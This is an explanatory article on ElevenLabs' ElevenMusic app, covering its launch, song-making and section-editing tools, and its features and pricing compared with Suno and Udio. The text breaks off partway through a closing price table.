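# ElevenMusic: ElevenLabs' AI music app and its competition with Suno and Udio

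## What ElevenMusic is and how it was launched

ElevenMusic is an app and website for making songs with artificial intelligence and listening to songs other users have made. A user types a description of a song and gets a finished recording. ElevenLabs, a company known for synthetic voices, released the app for iPhone and iPad on 1 April 2026 and held a larger launch for the service at the end of that month. Reporters immediately described it as a competitor to Suno and Udio, two AI song generators with established audiences.

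A generator of this kind turns a written prompt into a recorded song. The user describes the song in ordinary words, and may specify a genre, a mood, a tempo or the language of the singing. According to Roques (2026) in *ElevenMusic*, a guide to the app on the technology site Gizmodo, the model then produces the melody, instruments, vocals and mix within seconds. The user does not need an instrument or any knowledge of recording.

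Some people make AI songs only for themselves. In *The VC betting $5.4 billion that Suno is the future of music*, Lazarus (2026) interviewed Amy Wu Martin, a Suno investor who uses it to make songs for her son. Wu Martin argues that once a song costs almost nothing to make, people will make songs without hoping for an audience or an income. She has a financial stake in that claim, but it is relevant to ElevenMusic because ElevenLabs designed the app expecting people to also want to hear and rework each other's songs.

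### The three companies

Mati Staniszewski and Piotr Dąbkowski founded ElevenLabs in 2022 and began with text-to-speech, software that reads text aloud in a human-sounding voice. The company, which has headquarters in London and New York, later added transcription, dubbing, sound effects and music. It does much of its business with other companies, such as Deutsche Telekom and Revolut, which use its voice agents to hold spoken conversations with customers. ElevenLabs (2026) attributed its rapid revenue growth to clients like these.

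Suno's whole business is music. It was also founded in 2022 and is based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, according to a Contrary Research profile (Tianshi, 2026). More than 100 million people have used its generator and more than 2 million pay for it, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026). In June 2024 the trade body of the three major labels (Universal Music Group, Sony Music and Warner Music Group) sued Suno, accusing it of training its models on their recordings without permission. Warner settled in November 2025 and became a partner, but Universal and Sony were still in court as of July 2026 (Lazarus, 2026). In September 2026 Suno released a new generation of models, v6, trained partly on music licensed from Warner, and said it would retire the old ones.

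Lazarus calls Udio Suno's main rival. The labels sued Udio too, and it agreed to stop users from downloading the songs they make on the service, a restriction that Suno has refused to accept. The industry calls this arrangement a "walled garden". Music Business Worldwide's *After Universal, Warner, and Merlin deals, now Udio inks licensing agreement* traces the contracts that followed with two of the major labels, the music publisher Kobalt, and Merlin, which negotiates for independent labels. Universal Music Group (2025) announced that it would open a new licensed service with Udio in 2026. That September the service was still in development, according to ArtistDirect's *Universal Music Group Teams With ElevenLabs to Launch Fan-Focused AI Remix Platform* (2026), so Udio was still rebuilding when ElevenMusic launched.

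### Names that differ by a space

In its help pages, ElevenLabs calls the AI model that generates the music "Eleven Music", in two words, and the consumer app "ElevenMusic", in one word. The company doesn't always follow this distinction. The app's title in the App Store is one word, but in June 2026 its description there still used "Eleven Music" throughout. ElevenCreative is the company's separate production platform, where people who make videos or advertisements can generate music along with voice-overs and sound effects.

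| Name | What it is | Intended users | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven Music | The family of music-generating models, with versions such as Music v2 and Music v2.5 | None directly; the products below run on it | None of its own |
| ElevenMusic | The app and its website, for making, hearing, remixing and sharing songs | Hobbyists, musicians, listeners | Free tier, or its own Pro subscription |
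| Music in ElevenCreative | A music generator inside the production platform | Video makers, marketing teams, studios | A general ElevenLabs plan |
| ElevenAPI | Access for software that requests music automatically | Developers | A paid ElevenLabs plan |

ElevenMusic and ElevenCreative can both produce a complete song with vocals. *ElevenMusic vs. music in ElevenCreative* (White, 2026) suggests ElevenMusic for someone who wants a song and ElevenCreative for someone who needs music for a video, a jingle or a game. Only ElevenMusic lets users remix other people's tracks, which means having the model make a new track from an existing one. The two subscriptions are separate. Someone who pays for ElevenMusic Pro gets nothing extra in ElevenCreative, and a business with a large ElevenLabs plan cannot use any of it in ElevenMusic. ElevenLabs' *What is ElevenMusic?* says that existing customers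 also have to open a new account.

In June 2026, all the products ran on the same model, Music v2, according to ElevenLabs' *ElevenMusic, ElevenCreative Music, and ElevenAPI*. Its successor, Music v2.5, went live in the app on 11 September, the day Mulliner (2026) announced it in *Introducing Music v2.5, our best music model yet*. Any differences between the app and ElevenCreative are therefore mostly in their tools and terms.

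Two other ElevenLabs projects are easy to confuse with ElevenMusic. In August 2025 ElevenLabs mentioned an upcoming model called "Eleven Music Pro", which is unrelated to the app's Pro subscription. In September 2026 ElevenLabs (2026) announced an agreement with Universal, its first with a major label, to build a service where fans can remix songs by participating artists. ArtistDirect reported that this service had no name or release date yet and would run separately from ElevenMusic.

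### From the model to the app

ElevenLabs put its music model, Eleven Music, on its website on 5 August 2025. In its press release, it offered the model to businesses, creators, artists and "everyday users", promised music in any genre with or without vocals, and said that customers could use the results for nearly any purpose. It had already signed licensing deals with Merlin and Kobalt. There was no separate consumer product yet, so people made songs on the same website that companies used for voice-overs.

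Over the winter, the company built an audience for the model. In January 2026 it released the Eleven Album, with tracks that artists had produced using Eleven Music in styles from rap to film scoring. The famous artists involved were Art Garfunkel and Liza Minnelli. In March it opened a Music Marketplace, where people can sell licences to songs they made with the model. Users had generated nearly 14 million tracks by then, according to the company. The marketplace belongs to ElevenCreative and those tracks all predate the app, so the figure doesn't measure the app's popularity.

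Meanwhile, the app had been listed in the App Store for several weeks before it was available. On 31 March the listing still read "Expected Apr 1, 2026", and the app was released on schedule on Wednesday 1 April. Music Business Worldwide's *ElevenLabs launches ElevenMusic iOS app, taking on Suno and Udio on mobile* gives the fullest account of the app at launch. Users could make up to seven songs a day for free, or pay $9.99 a month for more. Alongside the generator, the app had the features of an ordinary streaming service, with charts, new releases, and stations with names like Focus, Late Night and Cosmic.

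Music Business Worldwide described the app as the August platform coming to mobile. That description fits the model, but it is a little misleading about the product because customers of the older platform could not just keep using the same account and plan in the new app.

The wider launch followed about four weeks later. Music Business Worldwide's *ElevenLabs officially launches ElevenMusic as AI music creation and streaming platform* places it in the week of Thursday 30 April. ElevenLabs now promoted the app and the website together, and announced that people who published songs there could earn money from them. It also said that more than 4,000 independent and emerging artists were already creating on the platform. ElevenLabs did not explain whom it counted as an artist. Anyone can publish a song on the service after typing a sentence, so the figure could include casual users as well as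 working musicians.

ElevenLabs released Eleven Album Vol. 2 with the launch, with eight tracks for users to remix. The performers included Danger Twins, Justin Love and Kes. Unlike the January album, which relied on stars, this one featured songwriters and producers who had worked behind the scenes on major records. Its executive producer, Roahn "Firstborn" Hylton, has worked with artists including Nicki Minaj and Ariana Grande. Hylton stressed that real artists had made the songs and real singers had performed the vocals. According to ElevenLabs' help page, however, every track on the platform is built on the company's music model. Both statements can be true if the musicians recorded their voices and used the model for other parts, but ElevenLabs' launch announcement doesn't list who or what made each part of each track. The album is probably not representative of what a typed prompt produces.

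### The comparison with Suno and Udio

The technology news site TechCrunch covered the app on the day of its release and said ElevenLabs was going after Suno and Udio, a view repeated by the Korean news site DigitalToday. Music Business Worldwide made the narrower claim that the app brought ElevenLabs into "more direct competition" with the two companies on mobile, where both already had consumer apps.

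Music Business Worldwide used the qualifier "more direct" because it had already presented ElevenLabs as a challenger eight months earlier, in *Eleven Music, new AI rival to Suno, launches with Kobalt, Merlin deals*. The model could already turn a prompt into a song in August 2025. In April, ElevenLabs added a phone app for people with no professional use for music, the same people Suno and Udio serve. The app has a free daily allowance and a cheap subscription.

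The case for calling ElevenMusic a rival rested on that likeness. This was a reasonable inference from the product, but neither DigitalToday nor Music Business Worldwide quoted anyone at ElevenLabs naming Suno or Udio as a target. Neither outlet compared the sound of the songs or reported how many people had installed the app. Music Business Worldwide did point out that ElevenLabs had licences when it entered the market, while Suno and Udio started without them and ended up in court. That difference matters a great deal to record labels, but it is much less clear whether it matters to someone who wants a birthday song for a friend.

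ElevenLabs' own account gave more weight to listening. In the launch announcement, *Introducing ElevenMusic*, the company wrote that the service "connects listening, remixing, and original creation in a single system". Users are meant to find a song while listening, change its genre or tempo, publish the new version and perhaps earn something when others play it. The App Store description likewise put finding independent artists first and making songs second. These descriptions make ElevenMusic sound nearly as similar to Spotify as to Suno.

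One reason not to treat this as a rebuttal of the press is that, by the spring of 2026, Suno and Udio were also trying to combine listening to music and making it in one system. Suno has a feed for discovering and streaming songs and another for short videos, and Tianshi argues that the company is working toward a single platform for creation, streaming and social media. Universal Music Group described its planned service with Udio as a place to create, consume and stream music.

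ElevenLabs has since changed its emphasis. White, who leads growth for ElevenMusic and previously spent seven years at Spotify, wrote in November 2026 that the app is built around the song and around the user as songwriter. White still mentions discovery and sharing, but gives much more weight to writing and editing. The article was meant to help customers choose between two of the company's music generators, which may explain some of the change. Even so, ElevenLabs' description of the app is now much closer to the one reporters gave in April.

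### The company's finances at launch

ElevenLabs was well funded when it released the app. On 4 February 2026 it announced that it had raised $500 million at a valuation of $11 billion, more than three times its value a year before. The venture firm Sequoia Capital led the round, which brought the total raised since 2022 to $781 million. Both ElevenLabs and Music Business Worldwide call the round a Series D. DigitalToday called it a Series C, but that was the $180 million round of January 2025.

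Suno's investors valued it at $5.4 billion in June 2026. Lazarus reports that this was more than double its valuation seven months earlier, which implies that Suno was worth less than $2.7 billion when ElevenMusic launched. ElevenLabs' valuation was then more than four times Suno's.

ElevenLabs ended 2025 with a little over $330 million in annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of its current subscriptions and contracts) from all its products, while Suno had passed $300 million by February 2026 from music alone. ElevenLabs did not report its music revenue separately. It planned to use the new money mainly for voice agents for businesses, and listed music as one of several research areas. The $11 billion valuation shows that ElevenLabs could afford a long contest with Suno, but it is poor evidence that investors were betting on one.

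The figure is also out of date. More investors, including Nvidia and the actor Jamie Foxx, joined the round in May and took it past $550 million, according to Bloomberg's *Jamie Foxx, Squid Game Creator Invest in AI Startup ElevenLabs* (2026). On 30 September ElevenLabs announced a $300 million sale of employees' shares at a $22 billion valuation, according to the research firm Sacra. The money went to the employees, so the sale doubled the company's valuation without giving it more to spend on music.

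## How a song is made and edited in the app

To make a song in ElevenMusic, a user enters a short description, chooses a few settings and waits about a minute. In the app's first weeks, fixing one bad verse usually meant generating the whole song again. Over the summer of 2026, ElevenLabs added tools for reworking a song part by part, similar to those in Suno and Udio.

Take a user who wants a folk-pop song of about two and a half minutes for a friend who is moving to another city.

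### From a description to a first version

The user opens the Studio, the part of the app for making songs, and either writes a description in ordinary sentences or lists keyword tags for genre, mood and energy. The music journalist Wieduwilt, in *How to Use ElevenMusic*, a step-by-step guide from May 2026, got clearer results from tags than from sentences, though that is one person's experience and the app now has a newer default model. ElevenLabs' *Music*, a help page for the generator in ElevenCreative, similarly recommends naming a precise genre, then adding the instruments, mood and tempo. Describing the sound seems to matter more than describing the story. A prompt for the friend's song might be "folk pop, soft female vocals, acoustic guitar, warm, nostalgic, 96 BPM" (beats per minute). According to Roques, a prompt can also ask for the mood to change partway through.

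Lyrics have their own field, separate from the prompt, so the user can ask for a "nostalgic" song without the singer singing the word. If the user pastes in finished lyrics, the model builds the music around them. If the field is empty, the app writes lyrics from the prompt.

When the app writes the lyrics, a setting called Writing Engine determines which language model it uses. Wieduwilt lists the options as Deep, which uses an xAI model and aims for more nuanced words; Fast, which uses an OpenAI model; and Auto, which chooses for the user. Wieduwilt calls ElevenMusic the first consumer song generator to let users choose a model for each generation, but this choice affects only the lyrics. Eleven Music generates the melody, voice and instruments with every option.

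A slider sets the song's length. In May it ran from 15 seconds to five minutes, with an automatic option. Another setting, the instrumental switch, leaves out vocals, and Wieduwilt recommends turning it on before generating instead of trying to strip the voice out of a finished song. In ElevenLabs' API, turning on the equivalent switch guarantees an instrumental, but the model may still make one with the switch off, depending on the prompt.

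The user then presses Generate and waits 30 to 60 seconds. Free users get one version of the song and subscribers up to four. The same prompt can produce quite different songs, so it helps to have several versions to choose from. If none is right, Wieduwilt advises changing the prompt or the tags and generating again. Once the user is satisfied, they can publish the song to a public artist page.

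### Giving the model a song plan

A short prompt leaves most of the song's structure to the model, such as how long the verses are and where the chorus comes in. Developers who use the model through ElevenLabs' API can specify these details in a "composition plan", a structured description of the whole song.

ElevenLabs' *Composition plans* describes the current format, in which a plan is an ordered list of sections, which the company calls chunks. Each section has a name, a length, any lyrics, and lists of styles to include and avoid. "Style" covers almost anything about the sound, including genre, instruments, tempo, key and manner of singing. A plan can have up to 30 sections of 3 to 120 seconds each, and the song can last up to ten minutes. A developer sends either a plan or a prompt, not both.

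The format for the first model, Music v1, began with a list of styles for the whole song, followed by sections with their own styles and lyric lines, according to an older version of ElevenLabs' *Composition plans*. Developers could choose exact or looser section lengths, and ElevenLabs said the looser timing gave better audio quality. The newer format has no overall list. Instead, the styles of the first section set the tone and genre for the whole song, and ElevenLabs recommends giving at least six or seven styles early on.

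Here is a plan in the newer format for the friend's song, with invented lyrics:

| Time | Section | Lyrics and cues | Include | Avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00–0:20 | Verse 1 | Your boxes are stacked by the kitchen door / The cat is asleep in the last one / We said we'd be finished by half past four / It's midnight, we've hardly begun | folk pop, fingerpicked acoustic guitar, soft female vocals, brushed drums, upright bass, nostalgic, polished production, 96 BPM, G major | electronic, aggressive, a cappella |
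| 0:20–0:40 | Chorus | So leave me the lamp, leave me the chair / Leave me a reason to visit you there / It's only an hour, it's only a train / Leave me the kettle, I'll fill it again | fuller strumming, vocal harmonies, steady drums | sparse |
| 0:40–1:00 | Verse 2 | You found the map from our first bad trip / The coffee stain looks like Spain / We folded it wrong and we felt it rip / And drove the whole way in the rain | intimate vocals, light drums | loud |
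| 1:00–1:20 | Chorus | Same words as before | full band, vocal harmonies | sparse |
| 1:20–1:40 | Solo | {guitar solo} | melodic acoustic guitar, soft drums | vocals |
| 1:40–2:10 | Last chorus | Same words, with the last two lines sung twice | layered harmonies, full band at its loudest | minimal |
| 2:10–2:30 | Outro | (ooh) | quiet humming, guitar fading out | abrupt ending |

The lengths follow from the tempo. At 96 beats per minute, a four-beat bar lasts 2.5 seconds, so a 20-second section is exactly eight bars, with two for each lyric line. The whole song is 60 bars, or 150 seconds. ElevenLabs does not require whole bars, but a section that stopped mid-bar would probably sound cut off. The company's example uses sections of 16 and 8 seconds at 120 beats per minute, or eight and four bars.

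Parentheses mark sounds for the singer, such as "ooh", and curly braces mark short directions, such as a guitar solo. Anything that applies to a whole section, such as whispered singing, goes in the list of styles. The lyrics can be in any language, but the styles must be in English. If the styles include copyrighted content, the system rejects the plan and suggests an alternative.

Developers don't have to write the plan themselves. ElevenLabs' *Create composition plan* describes a request that has the model draft one from a prompt without using credits, and the developer can correct the draft before paying for the audio. Classmethod, a Japanese IT company, tried this with Music v2, asking for ten seconds of instrumental music with a soft intro, a brighter main part and a clean ending. The model returned a plan with those three sections and gave the intro three seconds, the shortest length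 the format allows. It listed vocals, "aggressive" and "heavy metal" as things to avoid.

All of this describes the developer interface. ElevenLabs says its music products share the same technology, so the plan format is good evidence of what the model can do with detailed instructions. It is weaker evidence of what happens when someone types a prompt into the app, because ElevenLabs has not said whether the app drafts a plan first.

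The company has disclosed even less about the model itself. Some song generators predict a recording piece by piece, much as a chatbot predicts words. Others start from noise and refine it into music, and some combine the two. In its documentation and version announcements, ElevenLabs doesn't say which method Eleven Music uses, how large the model is or how it learned to follow section boundaries. *From Clip to Composition* reported that in its early days Udio had also shared few details about how it built its model. Users of either service have to learn by trial and error which instructions work.

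### Music v2 and v2.5

The app launched with the first version of ElevenLabs' music model. ElevenLabs released Music v2 on 26 May 2026, less than two months after the app came out on the iPhone, and made it the new default. In *Introducing Music v2*, the company said the model could make songs that move from opera to heavy metal and back, sustain fast rap, and include sound effects. It also said the model was more reliable than before in languages other than English.

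The most important change for editing was better "inpainting", which means regenerating one part of a song and leaving the rest alone. Developers got v2 slightly later than app users, along with the plan format in the example above. *Introducing Music v2*, ElevenLabs' separate note for developers, presented the format as a way to get finer control over structure and pacing.

The maximum song length also seems to have grown. The Decoder's *ElevenLabs Music v2 promises opera-to-metal transitions without losing musical coherence* reported a five-minute limit for v2 at its release, and the app's slider had the same maximum in May. The current documentation lists a limit of ten minutes.

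Music v2.5 followed on 11 September. Mulliner said it produced richer melodies, more layered songs and more natural-sounding instruments. According to the ElevenCreative help page, v2.5 also follows prompts more closely, but its listed capabilities are the same as v2's. The September release was therefore mainly about sound quality, while v2 had changed what users could ask for. Neither announcement included a listening test, so the claims about quality are based only on the company's own statements.

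ElevenLabs made v2.5 the default in the app and kept v2 available. It says v2 is still the default in ElevenCreative, where users have to select v2.5 from a menu. Someone who types the same prompt into both products may be comparing two different models without realising it.

### Composer and the editing of single sections

ElevenLabs released Composer, the app's section-by-section editor, on 25 August. A user can start with a prompt, their own lyrics, an existing track or a blank page. They can then change each section's lyrics, style, tempo, energy, instruments, key and length, according to ElevenLabs.

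Suppose the user likes everything in the friend's song except the second verse. In Composer they can rewrite its words, ask for several new takes, compare them side by side and keep the best, while the rest of the song stays the same. They can also change the structure by swapping in a different solo, doubling the last chorus or extending the outro.

*Music inpainting*, part of ElevenLabs' developer documentation, shows how this kind of edit can work. A plan can mix new sections with slices of an existing recording, which the system inserts unchanged. To replace the second verse, a developer would keep the recording from 0:00 to 0:40, ask for a new 20-second section, and keep everything from 1:00 to the end, including the chorus that follows the verse.

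It is hard to make the new verse fit between two pieces of old audio. Each new section has a setting, from low to high, for how closely it should follow its neighbours. High is the default and gives the smoothest transitions, while low gives the model more freedom. The developer can also have the model imitate up to 30 seconds of existing audio, at one of four strengths. Imitating the old second verse should keep the new one close to it in character, but ElevenLabs doesn't promise that the melody will stay the same when the words change.

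Composer's controls closely match the fields of a song plan, so it probably writes such plans in the background, though ElevenLabs has not confirmed this. Music Business Worldwide's *ElevenLabs adds section-by-section song editing to ElevenMusic* points out that Music v2 could already regenerate a selected section in May, and describes Composer as a dedicated editor for that ability.

In the documented method for editing by section, the model remakes everything within a stretch of time. If a user likes the singing in the second verse but not the drums, asking for different drums will also produce a new vocal performance. To change only the drums, the user needs stems, the separated parts of the recording. The app can split a song into vocals, drums, bass and melody, and the user can then work on one of them in audio editing software.

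Some changes also make little musical sense for one section. Raising the key of the last chorus is common in pop, but slowing down only the second verse would cause two abrupt tempo changes. To slow down the whole song, the user would have to redo every section.

### Muse, Sounds and saved styles

Two days after Composer, ElevenLabs released Muse. White describes it only as "a conversational co-writer" that takes the user from an idea to a finished track. It is presumably meant for people who would rather discuss a song than fill in its settings. It may work like the chat box in ElevenCreative, where a user can type that the chorus should be more energetic or ask for a guitar solo after the second verse. Chatting is easier for someone who doesn't know musical terms such as "bridge", but it is less exact than choosing a key or a length in Composer.

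Two other tools help users get a consistent sound across several songs. With Styles, a user saves a description of a sound, or chooses one from the app, and applies it to later songs. Vocals, released on 22 July, lets a user take a voice from one of their own tracks or from the service's library and use it again.

Users can also upload recordings. White says that people can upload a track they have already produced and edit it section by section. Since 23 July, the app can also use a track as a reference for how a new song should sound. ElevenLabs explains the limits of references most fully for ElevenCreative, where a reference can be about 30 seconds long and the company screens it for copyright problems. The reference influences the instruments, production, tempo and mood, but the model doesn't copy the recording. Results get less reliable when the request is far from the reference, as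 when someone uploads jazz and asks for rap. The limits in the ElevenMusic app may be different.

Sounds, released on 13 August, is a free library of drum loops, bass loops, snippets of singing and similar material for people who build tracks from small pieces. Mulliner's *Sounds on ElevenMusic* presents it as an alternative to buying sample packs. Anyone with an account can download a sound and use it in their own music, or describe a missing one and have the model make it. Roques adds that users can set the tempo, key and number of bars. A four-bar drum loop at 96 beats per minute would last ten seconds and fit the friend's song exactly.

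Mulliner says that every sound a user generates in Sounds joins the public library, where others can find and download it. Songs can stay private in ElevenMusic, but Sounds is probably a poor choice for a professional producer who wants a drum loop that nobody else has.

### How the controls compare with Suno and Udio

Suno released its v6 models on 9 September, two days before Music v2.5. ArtistDirect's *Suno Launches v6 AI Music Models with Licensed Catalogs* (2026) describes the editing tools that came with them, and Music Business Worldwide covers Suno Studio, Suno's browser-based production software. Roques gives a short account of Udio, dated October.

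| Control | ElevenMusic | Suno | Udio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting material | Text, lyrics, audio | Text, audio, images, video | Text |
| Redoing one section | Yes, with separate settings for key, tempo, energy and more | Yes | Yes, by segment |
| Changing lyrics afterwards | By section | By line | No details from Roques |
| Making a song longer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Combining several songs | Open to developers; not among Composer's listed tools | Mashups | No details from Roques |
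| Reusing a voice | From the user's tracks or a library | From a recording of the user singing | No details from Roques |
| Separating a song into parts | Vocals, drums, bass, melody | Stems, plus isolated samples | No details from Roques |
| Editing by chat | Muse | Chat bar in Studio, in beta | No details from Roques |
| Choice of music model | v2.5 by default, v2 still available | v6 or v6-wild for subscribers, v6-mini for everyone | No details from Roques |

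Suno users could already redo part of a song when Composer arrived, so Composer mostly helped ElevenMusic catch up with its competitors. Whittaker's guide *Song Editor in Suno v5*, updated in March 2026, describes how Suno users can select part of a song on its waveform and remake, rewrite, extend or move it, with sliders for how much the new version should vary. Google added section replacement to its Flow Music service in July.

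ElevenMusic may still offer finer control within a section. ElevenLabs lists key, tempo, energy, instruments and length as separate settings, while ArtistDirect says only that Suno users can "tweak individual sections". Someone who wants the last chorus in a higher key can change that setting in Composer, but in Suno they may have to describe the change and hope the model follows it. Suno could also have settings that neither ArtistDirect nor Whittaker mentions.

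Suno seems to allow more precise lyric edits. According to ArtistDirect, v6 users can swap individual lines without regenerating the whole track. In Composer, changing one line of a verse regenerates the entire verse, so the user may lose a performance they liked. ArtistDirect doesn't specify how much of the audio changes in Suno, but if the neighbouring lines stay the same, this is a considerable advantage for anyone who cares about the lyrics.

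Suno also accepts more kinds of prompt. A user could start the friend's song from a photograph of the empty flat or a video of the last evening there. ElevenLabs can also write music to fit a video, but White places that feature under ElevenCreative, not the app. Images and videos are convenient starting points, but they don't really give finer control. A photograph of a flat doesn't specify tempo or key, so it leaves more for the model to fill in than a good written prompt would.

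The difference in voices is more surprising, given that ElevenLabs became known for synthetic speech. Suno's tool, Voices, generates new songs in the user's own voice, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno brings its voice clone tool to iOS and Android*. The user records or uploads their singing, or picks a track from their Suno library, from which Suno extracts the vocal. They then read a phrase aloud, and Suno compares it with the singing to check that both come from the same person. Only that user can generate songs with the voice. Free users have had a limited version since August.

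ElevenMusic's Vocals tool can also take a voice from a user's own tracks, and the app accepts uploaded recordings, so users may be able to make songs in their own voice there too. But Roques presents the tool as a way to keep the same singer from song to song and doesn't mention an identity check. Suno has the clearer procedure for someone who wants to hear themselves sing the friend's song.

Suno Studio offers the most to trained musicians. Version 2.0, from 13 August, added support for MIDI, a format that stores a piece's notes rather than its sound. Musicians can change a single note in a MIDI file and play the part on a different instrument. Music Business Worldwide doesn't explain how much of this happens inside Studio. ElevenLabs has announced nothing comparable for Composer, where the smallest editable unit is a section.

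Udio's tools are the hardest to judge. Roques says the service is for people who care about sound quality and creative control, and that users can extend, remix and edit songs segment by segment, though only subscribers get the advanced editing tools. Extending a recording was one of Udio's early features. From that description, its controls seem to resemble ElevenMusic's basic ones, without the separate settings for key or tempo that ElevenLabs lists. Udio users also depend more on the built-in tools because they cannot download a song to fix the drums, for example, in other software, as ElevenMusic users can.

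## Free limits and subscription prices compared with Suno and Udio

ElevenMusic, Suno and Udio all limit how many songs a user can generate, and getting one right usually takes several attempts. ElevenMusic launched with almost the same price and monthly allowance as Suno's cheapest subscription. Within weeks, ElevenLabs cut the allowances but kept the price, so based on the listed prices and allowances, a song now costs slightly more in ElevenMusic than in Suno.

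### ElevenMusic's prices and the cut in April

On 1 April, free users could make seven songs a day, and remixing someone else's track counted toward that limit. Pro cost $9.99 a month or $95.90 a year. Music Business Worldwide reported that Pro subscribers got up to 500 tracks a month, more than 500 GB of storage and a wider choice of styles and moods.

The yearly price works out at $7.99 a month. Paying yearly saves $23.98, or 20%, compared with twelve monthly payments of $9.99 ($119.88 in total), and is cheaper for anyone who stays at least ten months. A subscriber who used the full monthly allowance of 500 tracks paid about 2.0 cents a track on the monthly plan and 1.6 cents on the yearly plan.

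The original free allowance lasted less than a month. By 30 April, the free limit was five songs a day, according to The AI Musicpreneur's newsletter *You can now earn from AI music legally*. ElevenLabs sponsored that issue, so it is a poor guide to the app's quality but probably a reliable one to its limits. In May, Holguin's *ElevenLabs launches ElevenMusic, a new AI music generation platform* gave the same free limit and a new Pro limit of 400 songs a month for the same $9.99. The AI Musicpreneur's May review of ElevenMusic and ElevenLabs' undated help page, *Do I need to pay to use ElevenMusic?*, give the same two limits.

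ElevenLabs therefore lowered the free limit sometime between 1 and 30 April, most likely for the wider launch in the last days of the month. The newsletter doesn't give a monthly allowance for Pro, so that limit may have fallen at the same time or a little later.

The limits fell by 29% for free users and 20% for subscribers. The price of Pro didn't change, so monthly subscribers who use their full allowance now pay 2.5 cents a track, up from 2.0 at launch. Yearly subscribers now pay 2.0 cents. The help page gives no reason for the limits. ElevenLabs began offering to pay users for plays at about the same time, so it may have cut the limits to discourage people from flooding the service with songs. The cost of running the model would explain the cut equally well.

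Storage shrank far more. The May review lists 100 GB for subscribers, at most a fifth of the launch figure, and 5 GB for free users. A CD-quality recording takes up about 10.6 MB a minute, so a song of two and a half minutes needs about 26 MB. If ElevenLabs stores songs at that quality, a free user who made five a day would fill 5 GB in under six weeks, and a subscriber who made 400 a month would fill 100 GB in a little over nine months. The space would last much longer if the files are compressed, but the review doesn't specify whether they are.

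The limits of five songs a day for free users and 400 a month for subscribers still appear to be in force in early December. The help page is weak evidence by itself because it is partly out of date. It still lists ten high-quality downloads a month for subscribers, a number ElevenLabs raised in September. But the new download allowances Mulliner announced then match the song limits, presumably so that people can download everything they make. In late November White gave the price of Pro as $9.99 a month and didn't mention an allowance. The latest confirmation of the storage figures is from May.

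A free user who makes five songs every day has 150 after 30 days, and Pro offers less than three times as many. Many people will care more about Pro's extras than the number of songs. ElevenLabs says these include stem separation, style packs, cover art and song analytics. Users also need Pro to earn money from their songs.

### Suno's plans before and after v6

Suno sells credits, and a song normally uses five. In June 2026 its plan page, *Start making music for free*, listed 50 credits a day for free users, enough for ten songs. With yearly billing, the Pro plan cost $8 a month and included 2,500 credits (up to 500 songs), while Premier cost $24 a month and included 10,000 credits (up to 2,000 songs). Monthly billing costs $10 for Pro and $30 for Premier, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month*.

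ElevenMusic Pro launched one cent below Suno Pro's monthly price and ten cents below its yearly price of $96, with the same maximum of 500 songs. ElevenLabs very probably based these numbers on Suno's plan. The matching song limit is stronger evidence of this than the price, since Udio's cheapest subscription also costs $10 a month, or $8 with yearly billing. ElevenMusic never offered as many free songs as Suno, with a limit of seven a day compared with Suno's ten.

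ElevenMusic Pro matched Suno Pro until the cut in April. Suno Pro now gives 25% more songs for almost the same price, at 2.0 cents a song. Suno's Premier plan lowers this to 1.5 cents for someone who uses the full allowance, and ElevenLabs has no equivalent plan for people who want more than 400 songs.

Suno kept its prices the same when it released the v6 models in September. Its *v6 FAQ* gives the same rate as before, ten credits for a request that produces two songs. *¿Cuánto cuesta Suno en 2026?* (Blanco, 2026) listed the same prices and credits in October, as did *Suno Reviews, Pricing & Alternatives*, from the software directory Tools.us.org, in November. Suno did change the free plan's model, from v4.5-all in June to v6-mini, which Axios describes as faster and more efficient than the main model. Subscribers, who had the newer v5.5 in June, now have v6 and v6-wild.

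Some v6 features use credits faster. A prompt with many images or videos uses more than ten credits, and so does Max Mode, a setting that makes the model spend more effort on a song. Suno recommends Max Mode for songs longer than two minutes and for covers that should stay close to the original. The newsletter Roo Knows estimates that it costs double the normal rate, based on users' tests, not a figure from Suno. If that is right, a Pro subscriber who always used it could make 250 songs a month at 4.0 cents each, and ElevenMusic would be cheaper. Subscribers can also train a custom model on at least six of their own tracks for 100 credits, the price of 20 songs.

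The same newsletter reports that Suno began limiting downloads in September and charges $2.99 for each one beyond the monthly allowance. An extra download costs a Pro subscriber about 150 times as much as making another song, which costs about two cents.

Credits that come with a Suno plan expire at the end of the day or month. Subscribers can buy extra credits, which don't expire but which they can use only while subscribed.

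### Udio's plans

Udio also uses credits. In the example in Udio's *Credits and credit limits*, a request that produces two 32-second songs uses two credits. The Standard plan includes 2,400 credits a month and the Pro plan 6,000. Toolradar, which last checked Udio's prices on 25 November, lists Standard at $10 a month and Pro at $30, or $8 and $24 with yearly billing. These prices are the same as Suno's. Udio offers a seven-day free trial, according to its *Changing or canceling your subscription*.

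Udio's free plan comes with 10 credits a day and 100 a month, but sources disagree on how the two limits combine. Adi, in *Udio pricing 2026*, calls the ten a hard daily cap, which would limit users to 100 credits a month. Udio's help page gives the example of a user who spends ten credits in one day and then keeps making songs with the monthly allowance. On that reading, the 100 credits are additional to the daily ten, and a free user could spend up to 400 in a 30-day month. The Decoder's *AI music app Udio rolls out new features and subscription plan*, which covered the introduction of Udio's subscriptions, likewise described the daily ten as top-ups that expire the same day. Udio's help page is the better evidence, though it is undated.

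Udio's free users can also make 130-second songs, but only three a day, according to CostBench's *Udio Free Plan 2026*. Subscribers can make as many as their credits allow.

Unlike ElevenLabs, Udio has increased its subscribers' credit allowances without raising prices. Its $10 Standard plan originally included 1,200 credits, enough for about 1,200 half-minute clips, and now includes 2,400. Its $30 Pro plan has gone from 4,800 credits to 6,000. However, subscribers can no longer download the music they make.

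Udio's more expensive plan, Pro, costs 0.50 cents per credit, compared with 0.42 cents for Standard, whereas Suno's bigger plan is cheaper per song than its smaller one. Adi lists extra Udio credits at $3 for 100 or $25 for 1,000, which is six to seven times the Standard rate, although these credits never expire. ElevenLabs' help page mentions no way to buy extra songs, so a subscriber who reaches the 400-song limit presumably has to wait for the next month.

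The table shows the terms in early December 2026. The latest reports of ElevenMusic's storage limits and yearly price are from May, and the upload limits for Suno's subscribers are from June.

| Plan | Price per month | Per month with yearly billing | Allowance | Versions per request | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenMusic Free | $0 | – | 5 songs a day | 1 | 5 GB of storage |
| ElevenMusic Pro | $9.99 | $7.99 | 400 songs a month | Up to 4 | 100 GB of storage |
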